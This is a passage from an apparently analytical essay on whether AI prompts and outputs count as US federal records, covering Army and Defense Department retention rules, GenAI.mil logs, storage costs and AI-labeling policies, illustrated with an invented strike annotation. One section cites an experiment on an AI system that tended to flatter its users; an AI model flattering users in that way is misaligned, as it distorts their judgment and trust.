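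For most other AI records, the National Archives calls the use of AI "secondary". An email written by a model follows the schedule for emails, and a strike annotation written by a model follows the schedule for strike annotations. The Department of Defense's general instruction on records covers the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations around the world). The retention periods for operational records are probably in the second volume of Joint Staff manual 5760.01. Its categories go back at least to 1999, when the Joint Staff (1999) asked for approval of rules for the commands' operations, planning, and command and control records. It made a separate request that year for their information and legal records. A lawyer's annotation on a strike could plausibly be filed as an operations record or a legal record, and the choice may affect how long a command keeps it.

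### *Armstrong* and the missing parts of an electronic record

No court has ruled on whether a prompt is a federal record. The closest precedent is probably *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1993. The journalist Scott Armstrong and others had sued in January 1989, in the last days of the Reagan administration, to stop the White House from erasing its email system. Deleted messages from that system had already given investigators important evidence in the Iran–Contra affair.

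The government argued that it could erase the messages because staff had instructions to print any that were records, which made the electronic versions extra copies. The court disagreed because the printouts could lack information that the computer held, including who had received a message and when. It compared them to memoranda with the "to" and "from" lines cut off. An agency could treat the electronic version as a duplicate only if the paper version included all the significant information in it.

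The reasoning applies well to an agency that saves a model's answer and discards the information attached to it. Suppose that Major A had pasted the first draft into a word-processing file, and the command had deleted the log entry because it already had the text. The pasted copy would lack the time, the prompt, the sources and the model identifier. The time and the model identifier serve much the same purpose as the date of receipt and the sender on an email, so if the draft was a record, *Armstrong* is a good argument that the command destroyed part of it.

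It is a much weaker argument for keeping prompts in general. The approved annotation is not presented as a copy of the first draft, so the court's test for copies does not show that the draft must also be kept. A lawyer would first have to establish that the draft or prompt is a record, and *Armstrong* helps little with that when the only objection to treating it as one is that nobody circulated it.

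A later case, *Public Citizen v. Carlin* (1999), narrowed its practical effect. The same court upheld a general schedule that let agencies delete electronic versions of emails and word-processing files after copying them into a filing system, which could be on paper. The National Archives can therefore approve rules letting agencies delete originals if the copies are good enough. By analogy, it could let a command delete its drafting logs after exporting the important fields to the target folder, but a schedule that let commands keep only the final text would be harder to defend.

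### The objection that agencies can avoid oversight

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight. This could happen through the storage condition. An agency that buys a tool with no storage, or turns the storage off, produces fewer records than an agency that uses the same tool carefully, and it can do so without deleting anything or misleading anyone. Marcum likewise reads the memorandum as treating prompts as records only if agencies maintain them on their own systems. This reading is slightly stronger than the text, which gives examples of likely records without claiming to list them all, but an agency in a hurry will probably read it the same way.

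The media lawyer Steve Zansberg argues more broadly, in an article excerpted in Reason's *Are the Government's Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026), that the prompts and outputs officials use for public business should generally count as public records. A longer version, the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), explains that outputs alone are not enough because a chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, the model and the model's data. Zansberg reasons that since the public is allowed to know which people helped to make a policy, it should be able to know these things too.

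There is already some evidence that the exchanges can reveal information that a signed document does not contain. In 2025, reporters used Washington State's public records law to obtain city employees' conversations with ChatGPT. They found that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham, asking the state to fund a Native American tribe, had come word for word from the chatbot. However, Washington's law is separate from the Federal Records Act, and the reporters succeeded only because the conversations still existed.

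The best reply to Ramzanali and Mullins begins with the volume of material. According to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, an official put the number of AI users across the government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026. If each wrote ten prompts per working day, the total would be about 8.5 billion a year, most of them trivial. Existing policy also discourages such accumulation. The Department of Defense's *OSD Records and Information Management Program* (2023), which governs the Secretary of Defense's office and the agencies it services, limits new records to "those essential for the efficient conduct of official business".

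The memorandum also leaves in place the duty under section 3101 to document decisions adequately, so a command that left a strike unexplained would breach that duty whether or not its prompts were records. It does not stop an agency from keeping more. The U.S. Army (2025), for example, had already issued guidance that covers all user interactions with its AI systems, including prompts.

This is a good answer for the employee with the abandoned white paper but a poor one for Major A, because nobody can tell whether a strike is adequately documented without knowing what is missing, and the log is often the only way to find out. There are also very few strike annotations compared with the 8.5 billion prompts. The objection is therefore strongest against letting each agency or user settle the matter through their software settings. An agency could meet most of the objection by naming the types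 of decision for which staff must keep the exchange and not requiring it for others.

### The Australian approach

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* divides AI records into four types: outputs, inputs (prompts, instructions and parameters), source datasets, and the administrative records of running the system. AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record from the outset. Australian agencies can therefore largely avoid the American debate over whether something is a record at all and go straight to deciding how long to keep it.

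Agencies will generally not need to keep most prompts, and can delete them as part of normal administrative practice once they have served their purpose. If the final document is significant, concerns a high-risk or sensitive matter, or supports a decision, agencies should keep the model's outputs as "major drafts" when those outputs contributed significantly to the document or provide evidence of the decision. They may also have to keep the prompts and source data. An agency that cannot save the prompts it considers necessary should at least note where the inputs came from, and may need to consider whether it should be using AI for the task.

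Under these rules, the command would probably have to keep the first draft of the strike annotation, even if Major A had shown it to no one, because the matter is high-risk and the draft is evidence of how the annotation came to omit the families. The prompt that asked for one sentence would also be a strong candidate for retention. The guidance does not discuss military operations, and agencies still assess the risk themselves, so an Australian command could also misjudge it. But it would have to assess the risk before deleting anything, and it could not avoid doing so by buying software that stores nothing.

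### The dispute over presidential chatbot records

In the autumn of 2026 the same issue arose at the White House, where a different law applies. Cortellessa's *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026) described a meeting in December 2025 at which President Trump reportedly spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would celebrate. Trump ordered the capture a few weeks later. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) found no evidence that the chatbot had determined the operation.

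On 28 October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to the president that official prompts to any chatbot, and the answers, belong to the United States and must by law be preserved. They asked for a briefing by 11 November. Their letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), relies on the Presidential Records Act. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported an administration official's response that the White House keeps all the records the law requires. It is unclear from this response whether the official thinks the law covers prompts.

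The lawmakers have a stronger textual argument than they would have against an agency. The Presidential Records Act covers documentary material that the president or close advisers create or receive in activities related to their official duties. It excludes personal records, but its definition does not require material to be "appropriate for preservation", which is the main point of dispute over agency prompts. However, in 1991, at an earlier stage of the *Armstrong* litigation, the appeals court held that judges could not review a president's compliance with the Act's record-keeping duties.

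If the lawmakers are right, a question about Maduro's capture that the president types into a chatbot is a presidential record. When a planner at US Southern Command types the same question into the same chatbot, whether it is a record depends on the six circumstances in Fischer's memorandum, and probably on whether anyone saved the question.

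## The Army's 2025 instruction to retain prompts, and the cost of storage

A planner who typed that question into a system the Army runs would come under a stricter rule. On 26 August 2025, a year before the National Archives issued its memorandum, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, signed memorandum PPM CIO-081, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (U.S. Army, 2025). It requires the owners of Army AI systems to identify and secure all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, and to retain them "as official records". Garciga warned that the features that make AI fast and flexible could also let people get around records rules, privacy safeguards and the Freedom of Information Act on a large scale.

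The duty falls on the owners of systems and applications rather than their users. If an Army command owned the drafting tool in the invented strike example, the command would have to ensure that the tool captured both requests and both drafts, and Major A would not have to save anything. The memorandum requires system owners to capture "input, output, iteration, interaction, feedback, and adaptation", but doesn't define these words. Input presumably includes an attached report, and iteration presumably means successive drafts. The list doesn't mention model identifiers, retrieved sources or edits that people make afterwards. If Major A had pasted the second draft into a word processor and corrected it there, the system owner could have fully complied with the memorandum and still have no record of the correction.

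### Whether every exchange is a record

The memorandum gives system and application owners six tasks:

1. Assess the purpose and scope of the AI use, to determine how it affects recordkeeping.
2. Build in a way to mark and save what users ask and what the AI produces, treating both "as potential records".
3. Decide which parts of each exchange count as official records, judging by what they contain, how they arose and what they were for.
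4. Evaluate the captured material against records policies and retention schedules.
5. Document the criteria and reasoning behind these classifications.
6. Work with records management staff to comply with the law and Army guidelines.

Task 3 is hard to reconcile with the instruction to retain all interactions as official records, because if every exchange is already a record, nobody needs to work out which parts qualify. Garciga most likely wanted owners to capture everything, sort it, and keep what qualifies. This would explain the phrase "potential records", and it fits the memorandum's FOIA provisions, which refer to prompts and content that "qualify as public records". But an owner who deleted the rest would go against the plain words of the earlier instruction, so a cautious owner might delete nothing.

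The software has to capture an exchange before anyone judges its value. An Army command therefore cannot avoid making records by buying a tool that stores nothing. Ramzanali and Mullins found that the National Archives' approach leaves this loophole open.

The FOIA provisions require personnel who use prompts and AI content on official systems for public business to disclose them in response to requests, and system owners must be able to retrieve them efficiently. The memorandum doesn't mention FOIA's exemptions, but it cannot override them. *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) paraphrases this as a duty to disclose when personnel use AI prompts. That would be a much weaker rule, because a requester could learn that an officer had used a model without learning what the officer had asked.

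Personnel must also minimize data collection and write prompts that do not generate or disclose sensitive information. This makes a complete log less dangerous to hold but somewhat less useful as evidence, because an officer who leaves a detail out of a prompt to protect someone's privacy also leaves it out of the record.

### Keeping more than the National Archives requires

The Army may lawfully keep more than the National Archives would require. The National Archives accepts that an agency may log everything its employees do on work devices, including in AI systems, and the Army can make prompts into records by deciding to preserve them as evidence. Other laws may still limit what the Army collects. The National Archives' memorandum covers only the Federal Records Act and sets no policy on privacy or security.

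The status the Army gives its logs affects how easily it can delete them later. It could delete a log at any time if it kept it as non-record material. If it follows its instruction literally and treats every exchange as an official record, it needs an approved schedule before it can delete any of them, including a sergeant's request for a retirement poem. That exchange would probably count as a transitory record, but someone would still have to classify it as one.

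Keeping a scheduled record beyond its normal period can also require permission, which some schedules grant in advance. For example, the National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* sets a three-year period for privacy impact assessments but authorizes longer retention "if required for business use". That item does not concern AI logs, so the Army would have to check the wording of whichever item it applied to prompts, because a review of a strike could easily begin after a short retention period had ended.

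### Review and implementation

Garciga's office committed to reviewing the memorandum every year by 1 October. The 2026 review was due six weeks after the National Archives issued its own memorandum, so it would have been a good time to reconcile the two. The Army does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, and PPM CIO-081 stays in effect until the Army rescinds or replaces it. System owners do not appear to have published the classification criteria that task 5 calls for, though they may have written them internally. There is little public evidence about whether the instruction has changed what Army software keeps.

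The training that supports the instruction has since been reduced. The memorandum calls for annual training in several subjects, including cyber awareness and records management. Five weeks later, the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to mandatory training. The order, the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), directed the department to tailor records training narrowly to service members' roles. The U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026) then reduced cybersecurity and privacy training to once every five years. The secretary's order also called for automated information systems that would make training unnecessary. This is a sensible aim for prompts, because software can capture an exchange more reliably than a busy officer who has to remember to file it.

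The more serious gap is that the Defense Department's strictest retention rule may not cover the AI system that many soldiers use most. PPM CIO-081 applies to Army organizations, but that system, GenAI.mil, belongs to the department. The department launched it as a shared portal to commercial models in December 2025, less than four months after Garciga signed the memorandum, and the Army has since adopted it as its preferred general AI system (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The Army could tell its staff to export important exchanges from GenAI.mil to an Army system, but the memorandum doesn't clearly require this.

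### Rules in the other services

Neither the other services nor the department as a whole appears to have published an equivalent instruction. The U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes users responsible for what they enter, the output they accept, and labeling documents that contain that output, but it doesn't require them to keep the prompt. The Marine message that adopted the portal, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), makes users accountable for anything they produce with it without requiring them to keep the exchange. A plain-language guide for Marines, the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, recommends keeping "documentation of any AI-assisted official products", but it is not an order and doesn't specify what the documentation should contain.

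The Navy directed all its commands in January 2026 to move to GenAI.mil by the end of April, as CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026) reported. The Air Force came closer to the Army's position in practice. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) said that its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, "logged, and audited" all interactions. But this was a security measure, and a security office may need a log only until it has detected an intruder or investigated misuse, while an inquiry into a strike might need it years later.

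### What GenAI.mil keeps

GenAI.mil has "persistent chat histories", according to the U.S. Marine Corps, so users can return to earlier conversations. The department does not appear to have published how long the portal keeps them, whether users can delete them, or whether it keeps a separate copy that users cannot access. In the month the portal launched, DefenseScoop reported that the department had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training for it, beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

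The commercial version of ChatGPT keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it or an organization's retention policy removes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. After a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally schedules its permanent deletion within 30 days. ChatGPT Mil, the military version that the department added to the portal in August 2026, may well have different settings. If it doesn't, an officer could easily remove the evidence of a bad draft by deleting the chat.

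The department could prevent this with existing technology. Microsoft already lets customers set retention policies that automatically keep or delete prompts and responses for its own Copilot assistants and some other AI applications. A policy could set one retention period for everyone or different periods for different groups of users.

### The size and price of a complete log

The best public figures for GenAI.mil's volume date from May 2026. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users, more than 57 million prompts and 6.9 million uploaded documents since the launch. The number of users has since grown, but it is unclear by how much. According to Harper, a senior official put it at 1.7 million on 22 September, with about half a million using AI nearly every day. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more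 than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than the official's total. The officials may have been counting different things. No newer count of prompts seems to be public, so the calculation below uses the May figures.

Assume that an average exchange, meaning one prompt and its answer, takes up 20 kilobytes. This is roughly 3,000 words of plain English text, which is generous for most questions. The text of the whole log is then

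$$57{,}000{,}000 \times 20\ \text{kilobytes} = 1.14\ \text{terabytes},$$

which would fit on a single consumer hard drive. Attached sources take up far more space. If each exchange came with its own 5 megabytes of documents, the sources would add 285 terabytes.

Much of this would be duplication. If an officer asks eight questions about one report, the log needs only one copy of the report, linked to each exchange. The portal had received 6.9 million documents, about one for every eight prompts. At 5 megabytes each, storing every document once would take 34.5 terabytes, or 12% of the original figure. Comparing hashes would reduce this further, because the log could keep a single copy of a manual that a thousand people had uploaded. An updated report would have a different hash, so the log would keep it as a separate document, as a reviewer would want.

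The table also assumes a price of $30 per terabyte per month, which is within the range of ordinary list prices large cloud companies have charged in recent years. The department's actual price for secure storage may be several times higher, and backup copies would multiply the cost again.

| What the log holds | Terabytes | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.14 | $410 |
| Text, with 5 megabytes of sources stored separately for every exchange | 286 | $103,000 |
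| Text, with each uploaded document stored once | 35.6 | $12,800 |
| The same, plus an hour of video for one exchange in 100 | 1,176 | $423,000 |

The last row assumes that 1% of the exchanges each include a different hour of video, at 2 gigabytes an hour. That video would take up over 30 times as much space as all the text and documents together. GenAI.mil accepted only text documents and PDFs in January 2026, so the row better fits a targeting system that works with drone footage. Even there, the log might need only a link to the footage, provided that the intelligence archive keeps the same version for as long as the log is kept.

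Text would cost little to store even with heavier use. If half a million daily users each wrote ten prompts on 250 working days, the resulting 1.25 billion exchanges a year would take up 25 terabytes and cost $9,000 a year to store. The size of the sources affects the estimate more, especially because the count of uploaded documents leaves out web pages and anything the portal retrieves from agency databases.

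These volumes come almost entirely from work unlike targeting. GenAI.mil could not hold classified information when the services adopted it, so it should not have held live target folders. *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that when NOTUS asked whether the department's new tools could be used for targeting, an official described their security certification without answering the question. The number of exchanges that go into a strike annotation is also not public, but the total volume of text from targeting is probably small by comparison. If staff had used 20 exchanges for each of the 13,000 targets that the White House counted in the war with Iran, the text would come to 5.2 gigabytes.

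### The cost of deciding what to keep

Human appraisal costs far more than storage. If a records officer spent 30 seconds on each exchange, deciding whether it was a record and for how long to keep it, the May total would take

$$57{,}000{,}000 \times 30\ \text{seconds} = 475{,}000\ \text{hours}.$$

This equals a year of full-time work for about 228 people, which would cost $28.5 million at an assumed $60 an hour for pay and overheads. Thirty seconds is also optimistic for difficult cases. A records officer could dismiss the retirement poem in less time, but would need much longer to notice that Major A's first draft contained a warning missing from the approved annotation.

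Storing the text and one copy of each document for seven years would cost about $90,000 at the price assumed above. Storing a separate set of sources for every exchange would raise that to about $720,000, which is still one fortieth of the cost of appraisal. The volume of prompts is therefore a weak argument against storing them, but a much stronger one against having people sort them one at a time, which is one way to carry out tasks 3 to 5 of the Army's memorandum.

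The U.S. Army's *Managing and Protecting Army Records within Army 365 and Collaboration Platforms* (2024) bases email retention on the sender's or recipient's position. Designated senior officials' email goes to the National Archives for permanent preservation after 15 years. The system keeps everyone else's email for seven years and then deletes it automatically. Users still have to move important emails to a designated records area, but if they forget, the system keeps its copy for seven years.

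A similar rule for prompts could depend on the type of document. A drafting tool for strike annotations could label each exchange with the target's number and keep it as long as the target folder, while a general chatbot could delete its exchanges after a few years. The criteria in task 5 would then be a short list of document types, and nobody would have to open the exchanges to apply it. The email schedule covers email and other electronic messages, so the Army would probably need the National Archives to approve a separate item for AI exchanges. The rule would also let some important exchanges be deleted, such as those in which a planner asked the general chatbot about a target.

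### Search, secure hosting and migration

Even if storage is cheap, searching a log and reviewing the results can take a lot of staff time. A search for every exchange about a particular town may return hundreds of irrelevant ones that happen to mention it, and staff have to read the results before releasing them. If a search returned 2,000 exchanges and each took two minutes to review, one request would take about 67 hours. Good labels added at the time of capture, such as a target number or the name of the final document, would reduce this time. They would also help an investigator, who would otherwise have to guess which words Major A had used.

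Secure hosting raises the price of storage by an amount that is hard to estimate from public information. Harper quotes an official on plans to put advanced models on the department's secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programs, whose material only a small group may see. Each network would probably need its own log, search tool and cleared administrators. Even at ten times the assumed price, a year's storage for the text and single copies of documents would cost $128,000. The capacity shortage that the department's chief digital and AI officer warned about in September 2026 was in the computing power needed to run the models.

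Moving records becomes a problem when the department replaces a system, which in AI can happen within a year or two. The U.S. Army's *Army Records Management for Decommissioning Systems* (2025) requires owners to plan the transfer of records before retiring a system, keep the records in a usable format, and preserve the link between each record and its metadata (descriptive information such as its date and author). For an AI log, this would mean moving the prompts, answers, sources and version numbers together. If the links broke, a reviewer might have all the prompts and reports but not know which report the model had read for which prompt.

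The Air Force's NIPRGPT is a recent example of a migration going wrong. More than 700,000 people across the department had used it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that users had three weeks to move after GenAI.mil launched, with no export tool. Chat histories would become unavailable when the system closed, and uploaded files would not transfer automatically. The Air Force assumed that official products were already in its repositories, and a spokesperson said it was still completing a plan for the stored data. The Air Force may have kept a copy of the histories.

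A memo advised anyone whose critical content existed only in NIPRGPT to "export or reconstitute it" and store it in an official repository. Reconstituting may work for a lost slide, because a new slide can do the same job, but a prompt that an officer rewrites from memory shows only what the officer now believes they asked.

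## Defense rules for labeling AI-generated content

An officer who can no longer retrieve an exchange with a model can still label the finished document to show that a model helped write it. The label may be a visible notice or data embedded in the file. Unlike a log of the exchange, it does not show how the model was used.

Suppose the invented strike annotation had ended with the label "Drafted with AI and reviewed by Major A". The label would have been true, but Colonel B wouldn't have learned from it that the first draft mentioned displaced families, or that Major A had asked for a single sentence. However, Colonel B would have seen the label before approving the annotation, whereas investigators usually read a log after the strike. The label might have been reason enough to open Report 118.

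### The public affairs instruction

The most detailed public rule on labels is the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Instruction 5400.19, 2025). It binds every part of the department, including the combatant commands, but only in public affairs (PA) work such as news releases, photographs and social media posts. It "does not apply to the use of AI capabilities for non-PA DoD activities", so it does not cover target assessments.

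For written material, the instruction has a decision matrix that sorts releases into three levels of sensitivity, from those that involve national security or sensitive operations down to routine announcements that follow a template. The rules are the same at all three levels. Staff must add a notice if AI creates content "central to the content of the final product," and the matrix recommends one if AI only edits, for example to improve readability. A press officer therefore has the same duty whether a model wrote a statement about a strike or an announcement that a base gate will close early. Editing also requires a notice if readers would probably misunderstand the material without one, or if the material carries an individual's byline.

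The notice must give the purpose or extent of the AI use and state that staff reviewed the material before release. The same information goes into the description field of the file's metadata. If asked, staff must also be able to identify "any specific elements" that AI created. This comes close to requiring an edit history, because few people could reliably remember those elements after several rounds of changes. The instruction doesn't specify who may ask or how long after publication. It mentions prompts mainly as a security matter. Staff must report new, repetitive and unexpected outputs, along with the prompts that produced them, because they may be signs of a compromised model.

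The rule for images is stricter. Visual information that staff create or edit with generative AI "will cite the use of generative AI", and they must label realistic pictures as photo illustrations. The last of 12 questions in a second matrix is whether people might mistake the picture for a photograph. If so, staff must rework it until nobody would, even if another user removed the label. This precaution is sensible, but there is no equivalent for text, so a sentence that an officer copies from a labeled annotation into an order looks like any other sentence.

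The instruction also encourages "durable content credentials" on all official images, whether or not AI was used. These credentials are cryptographically sealed metadata that can record where an image came from and how people edited it, so they serve as both a label and a partial log.

Human approval is required. Before using generative AI to produce public material, an organization needs a plan that specifies who will review the output and verify that it is appropriate to release. The reviewer may check that quotations are correctly attributed, that the sources are authoritative and that no newer source has superseded them. Staff must not release material they cannot verify.

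The instruction's most important provision for decision records may be that the department's chief information officer "defines metadata requirements for AI-generated content". One stated purpose is managing records. The instruction doesn't list the fields or set a deadline. If the chief information officer required a model identifier and a link to the original exchange, a command could use the same fields in a target folder. A yes-or-no field would only label the content as AI-generated.

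The instruction would require a notice on a news release about the strike on the annex if a model wrote the release's main content, but not on the annotation that helped to justify the strike. The department says it requires the notices to protect public trust, and the public doesn't read target folders. Yet Colonel B, who does read them, arguably needs the warning more than a newspaper reader does.

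### Service guidance and an Air Force proposal

Army and Marine Corps guidance extends to internal documents. Under the Department of the Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), users "should label any document" they created wholly or partly with the output of such tools. The U.S. Marine Corps adopted nearly the same sentence five months later but made users "responsible for labeling any document" of this kind. This reads as a duty, whereas the Army's version is a recommendation, but the Marine Corps document is titled "guidance" and doesn't prescribe any wording for the label or any penalty for leaving it out.

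"Any document" naturally includes operational orders, target assessments and legal annotations, among many other things. Taken literally, the Marine guidance would require a label on a 40-page order even if a model had rewritten only one sentence. Both services let users decide whether to add a citation, so a reader may not learn which sentence the model rewrote.

It is also unclear how far this guidance applies to the headquarters that run strikes. The Army's guidance covers its own headquarters, commands and reserve forces, but a combatant command has staff from every service and belongs to none of them. If Major A were an Army lawyer at US Central Command, whether AI-generated text was labeled might depend on Major A's personal habits.

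The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a comparable rule for official writing. DeLaCerda (2024), an Air Force lawyer, proposed one in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, an article for Air University, the service's center for professional education. Any document written with generative AI would carry a prominent disclosure, a certification that a human had verified the generated text, and a citation for each generated passage. Spelling checkers and search engines would be exempt. DeLaCerda suggested putting the rule in the Air Force's manual on official communications or in its writing handbook, with stricter versions for lawyers if necessary. The article gives DeLaCerda's personal views and is not binding.

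The certification is modeled on court practice. A federal judge in Pennsylvania, for example, requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI in a filing and certify that they have verified every citation. Certification works well against invented cases and other false statements that look factual. DeLaCerda cites a study in which two legal AI tools designed to avoid such errors still made them 17 to 33% of the time. Certification works less well against omissions. Major A could honestly have certified the approved sentence, since surveillance did detect nobody in the annex on three nights.

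Citations would also work poorly for the same sentence. The model wrote the first six of its 15 words ("Expected civilian harm is low because"), and Major A wrote the rest. A careful writer could cite the model for those six words, but would have nowhere to put a citation for the warning that had disappeared.

### Labels and sources in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies have a binding rule that may cover some of the material used to decide on a strike. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates these agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2025. It requires agencies to inform recipients, "such as through a watermark", when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may leave the notice out for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.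 The directive also requires them to keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and outputs as far as practicable, which calls for something closer to a log than a watermark.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already labels some of its products. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) that goes around products made without human involvement. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the template includes a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image, distributed the product or did both. Software fills in the details for each product. Whitworth wanted commanders to know about the machine's role so that they could ask more questions. The agency declined to release an image of the template, so outsiders cannot check how clear it is. Because the template is for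 fully automated products, it also doesn't cover the more common case in staff work, in which a person edits a model's draft.

ODNI's older directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. If a source may disappear, as a chat transcript might, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. This rule was probably written for chats between analysts, but its wording also fits an exchange with a model. For urgent military operations, analysts may send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The directive applies only to types of report that agencies have designated, so it may not cover a target folder.

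ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a supplementary standard, 206-01, with its parent directive. Federal News Network reported that the standard dates from December 2024 and sets out how to cite public and commercial information, including AI-generated reporting and generative AI services. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for a company that sells open-source intelligence tools, reproduces the standard's example of a citation to a generative model. The citation names the platform and quotes the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. An analyst who followed the example would preserve the prompt in the finished report even if the logs were deleted. But the standard was written for open sources, and it is doubtful that it covers a model that summarizes classified surveillance reports.

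| Rule | Status | Label on an AI-drafted order, target assessment or legal annotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5400.19 (Department of Defense) | Binding | No, public affairs only |
| U.S. Marine Corps guidance | Worded as a duty | Yes, for Marine Corps users |
| Department of the Army guidance | Recommendation | Recommended for Army users |
| DeLaCerda's framework | Proposal | Yes, if the Air Force adopted it |
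| Directive 505 (ODNI) | Binding on intelligence agencies, with exceptions | Only on intelligence data, which may include part of a target assessment |
| Directive 206 (ODNI) | Binding for designated reports | No, it requires sources |

No public department-wide rule appears to require a label on these documents. Individual commands may have their own rules, and some of those may be classified.

### Whether labels change how people read

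A label is useful to a commander only if it changes what the commander does. The evidence comes mostly from civilians, and it suggests that just stating that AI was used may do very little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 participants and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. The experiment compared a group that saw no label with groups that saw a basic AI disclosure, a warning about flattery, or a warning about flattery and its effects.

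The basic disclosure made no statistically detectable difference. The warning about flattery lowered participants' trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 43rd. Neither warning reduced the influence of the system's advice much. The participants probably already knew they were dealing with AI, so the basic disclosure may have given them no new information. Colonel B, by contrast, might not know that a model had drafted the annotation.

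A smaller experiment tested the effect of more detailed labels. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some articles had no disclosure, some had a one-line disclosure, and some had a paragraph describing the AI's tasks and the human review. After each article, readers could spend a token to see its source. They believed their tokens were limited, so each check seemed to leave fewer for later articles.

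Readers' trust fell only with the detailed disclosure, but they checked sources more often with either kind, and most often with the detailed one. Prajod and colleagues treat this checking as a sign of lower trust, which is a problem for a newspaper. For a strike annotation, more checking would be a good result, because a commander who opened Report 118 would find the missing warning. However, for lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure mentioned only editing, while the detailed one added help with structure and fact-checking, so readers may have reacted to the larger role for AI and not to the amount of detail.

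Officers may also react differently from newspaper readers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries, the cadets were less prone to rely too much on the algorithm or to reject it too readily. Only 44.6% of the cadets invited took part, and none was deciding on a real strike. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that officers would treat a label as information and not simply as a reason to distrust the document.

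### When most documents carry a label

So many staff now use GenAI.mil that a labeling rule, if followed honestly, could soon put the same notice on most of their documents. If 97 of the 100 annotations a commander reads in a month carry the notice, the commander cannot use it to choose which five to check.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed that the set mixed human and AI writing. If every annotation carried a label, the labels might therefore stop lowering trust. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure reduced trust whether or not people already suspected AI use, so the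 loss of trust may be more durable than the Airbnb result suggests.

Labeling only some documents carries a different risk, that readers will trust the unlabeled ones more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also describes research in which putting warnings on disputed content made items without warnings seem more credible. The effect persisted even after researchers explained the labeling policy. If AI labels have the same effect, the Army's "should" could be worse than either a firm rule or no rule, because careful officers would label their drafts and careless officers' unlabeled annotations would look more reliable.

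DeLaCerda opposes requiring every document to state whether AI was used, because the Air Force already trusts authors not to plagiarize and does not ask them to certify that they have not. But DeLaCerda accepts that the requirement would become more appropriate if people generally used AI without acknowledging it.

Varying the label's content, as the geospatial agency's matrix does, is a better answer to the problem of volume. Even if every annotation had a label, a commander could learn something from one that said "model shortened this text twice." Most of the readers in the news experiment who preferred a one-line disclosure also wanted more detail on demand. A drafting tool that keeps a log could generate the line automatically and link it to the relevant log entries. Colonel B could then open the first draft, with its warning about the families, before approving the strike annotation.

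## Police reports written with AI and the duty to keep the first draft

Since January 2026, California has required police agencies to keep the AI's first draft of an official report for as long as they keep the report itself. This is the closest civilian test of such a rule for military records, because the officer signs an AI-drafted account that may later justify an arrest or a shooting.

### How Draft One writes a report

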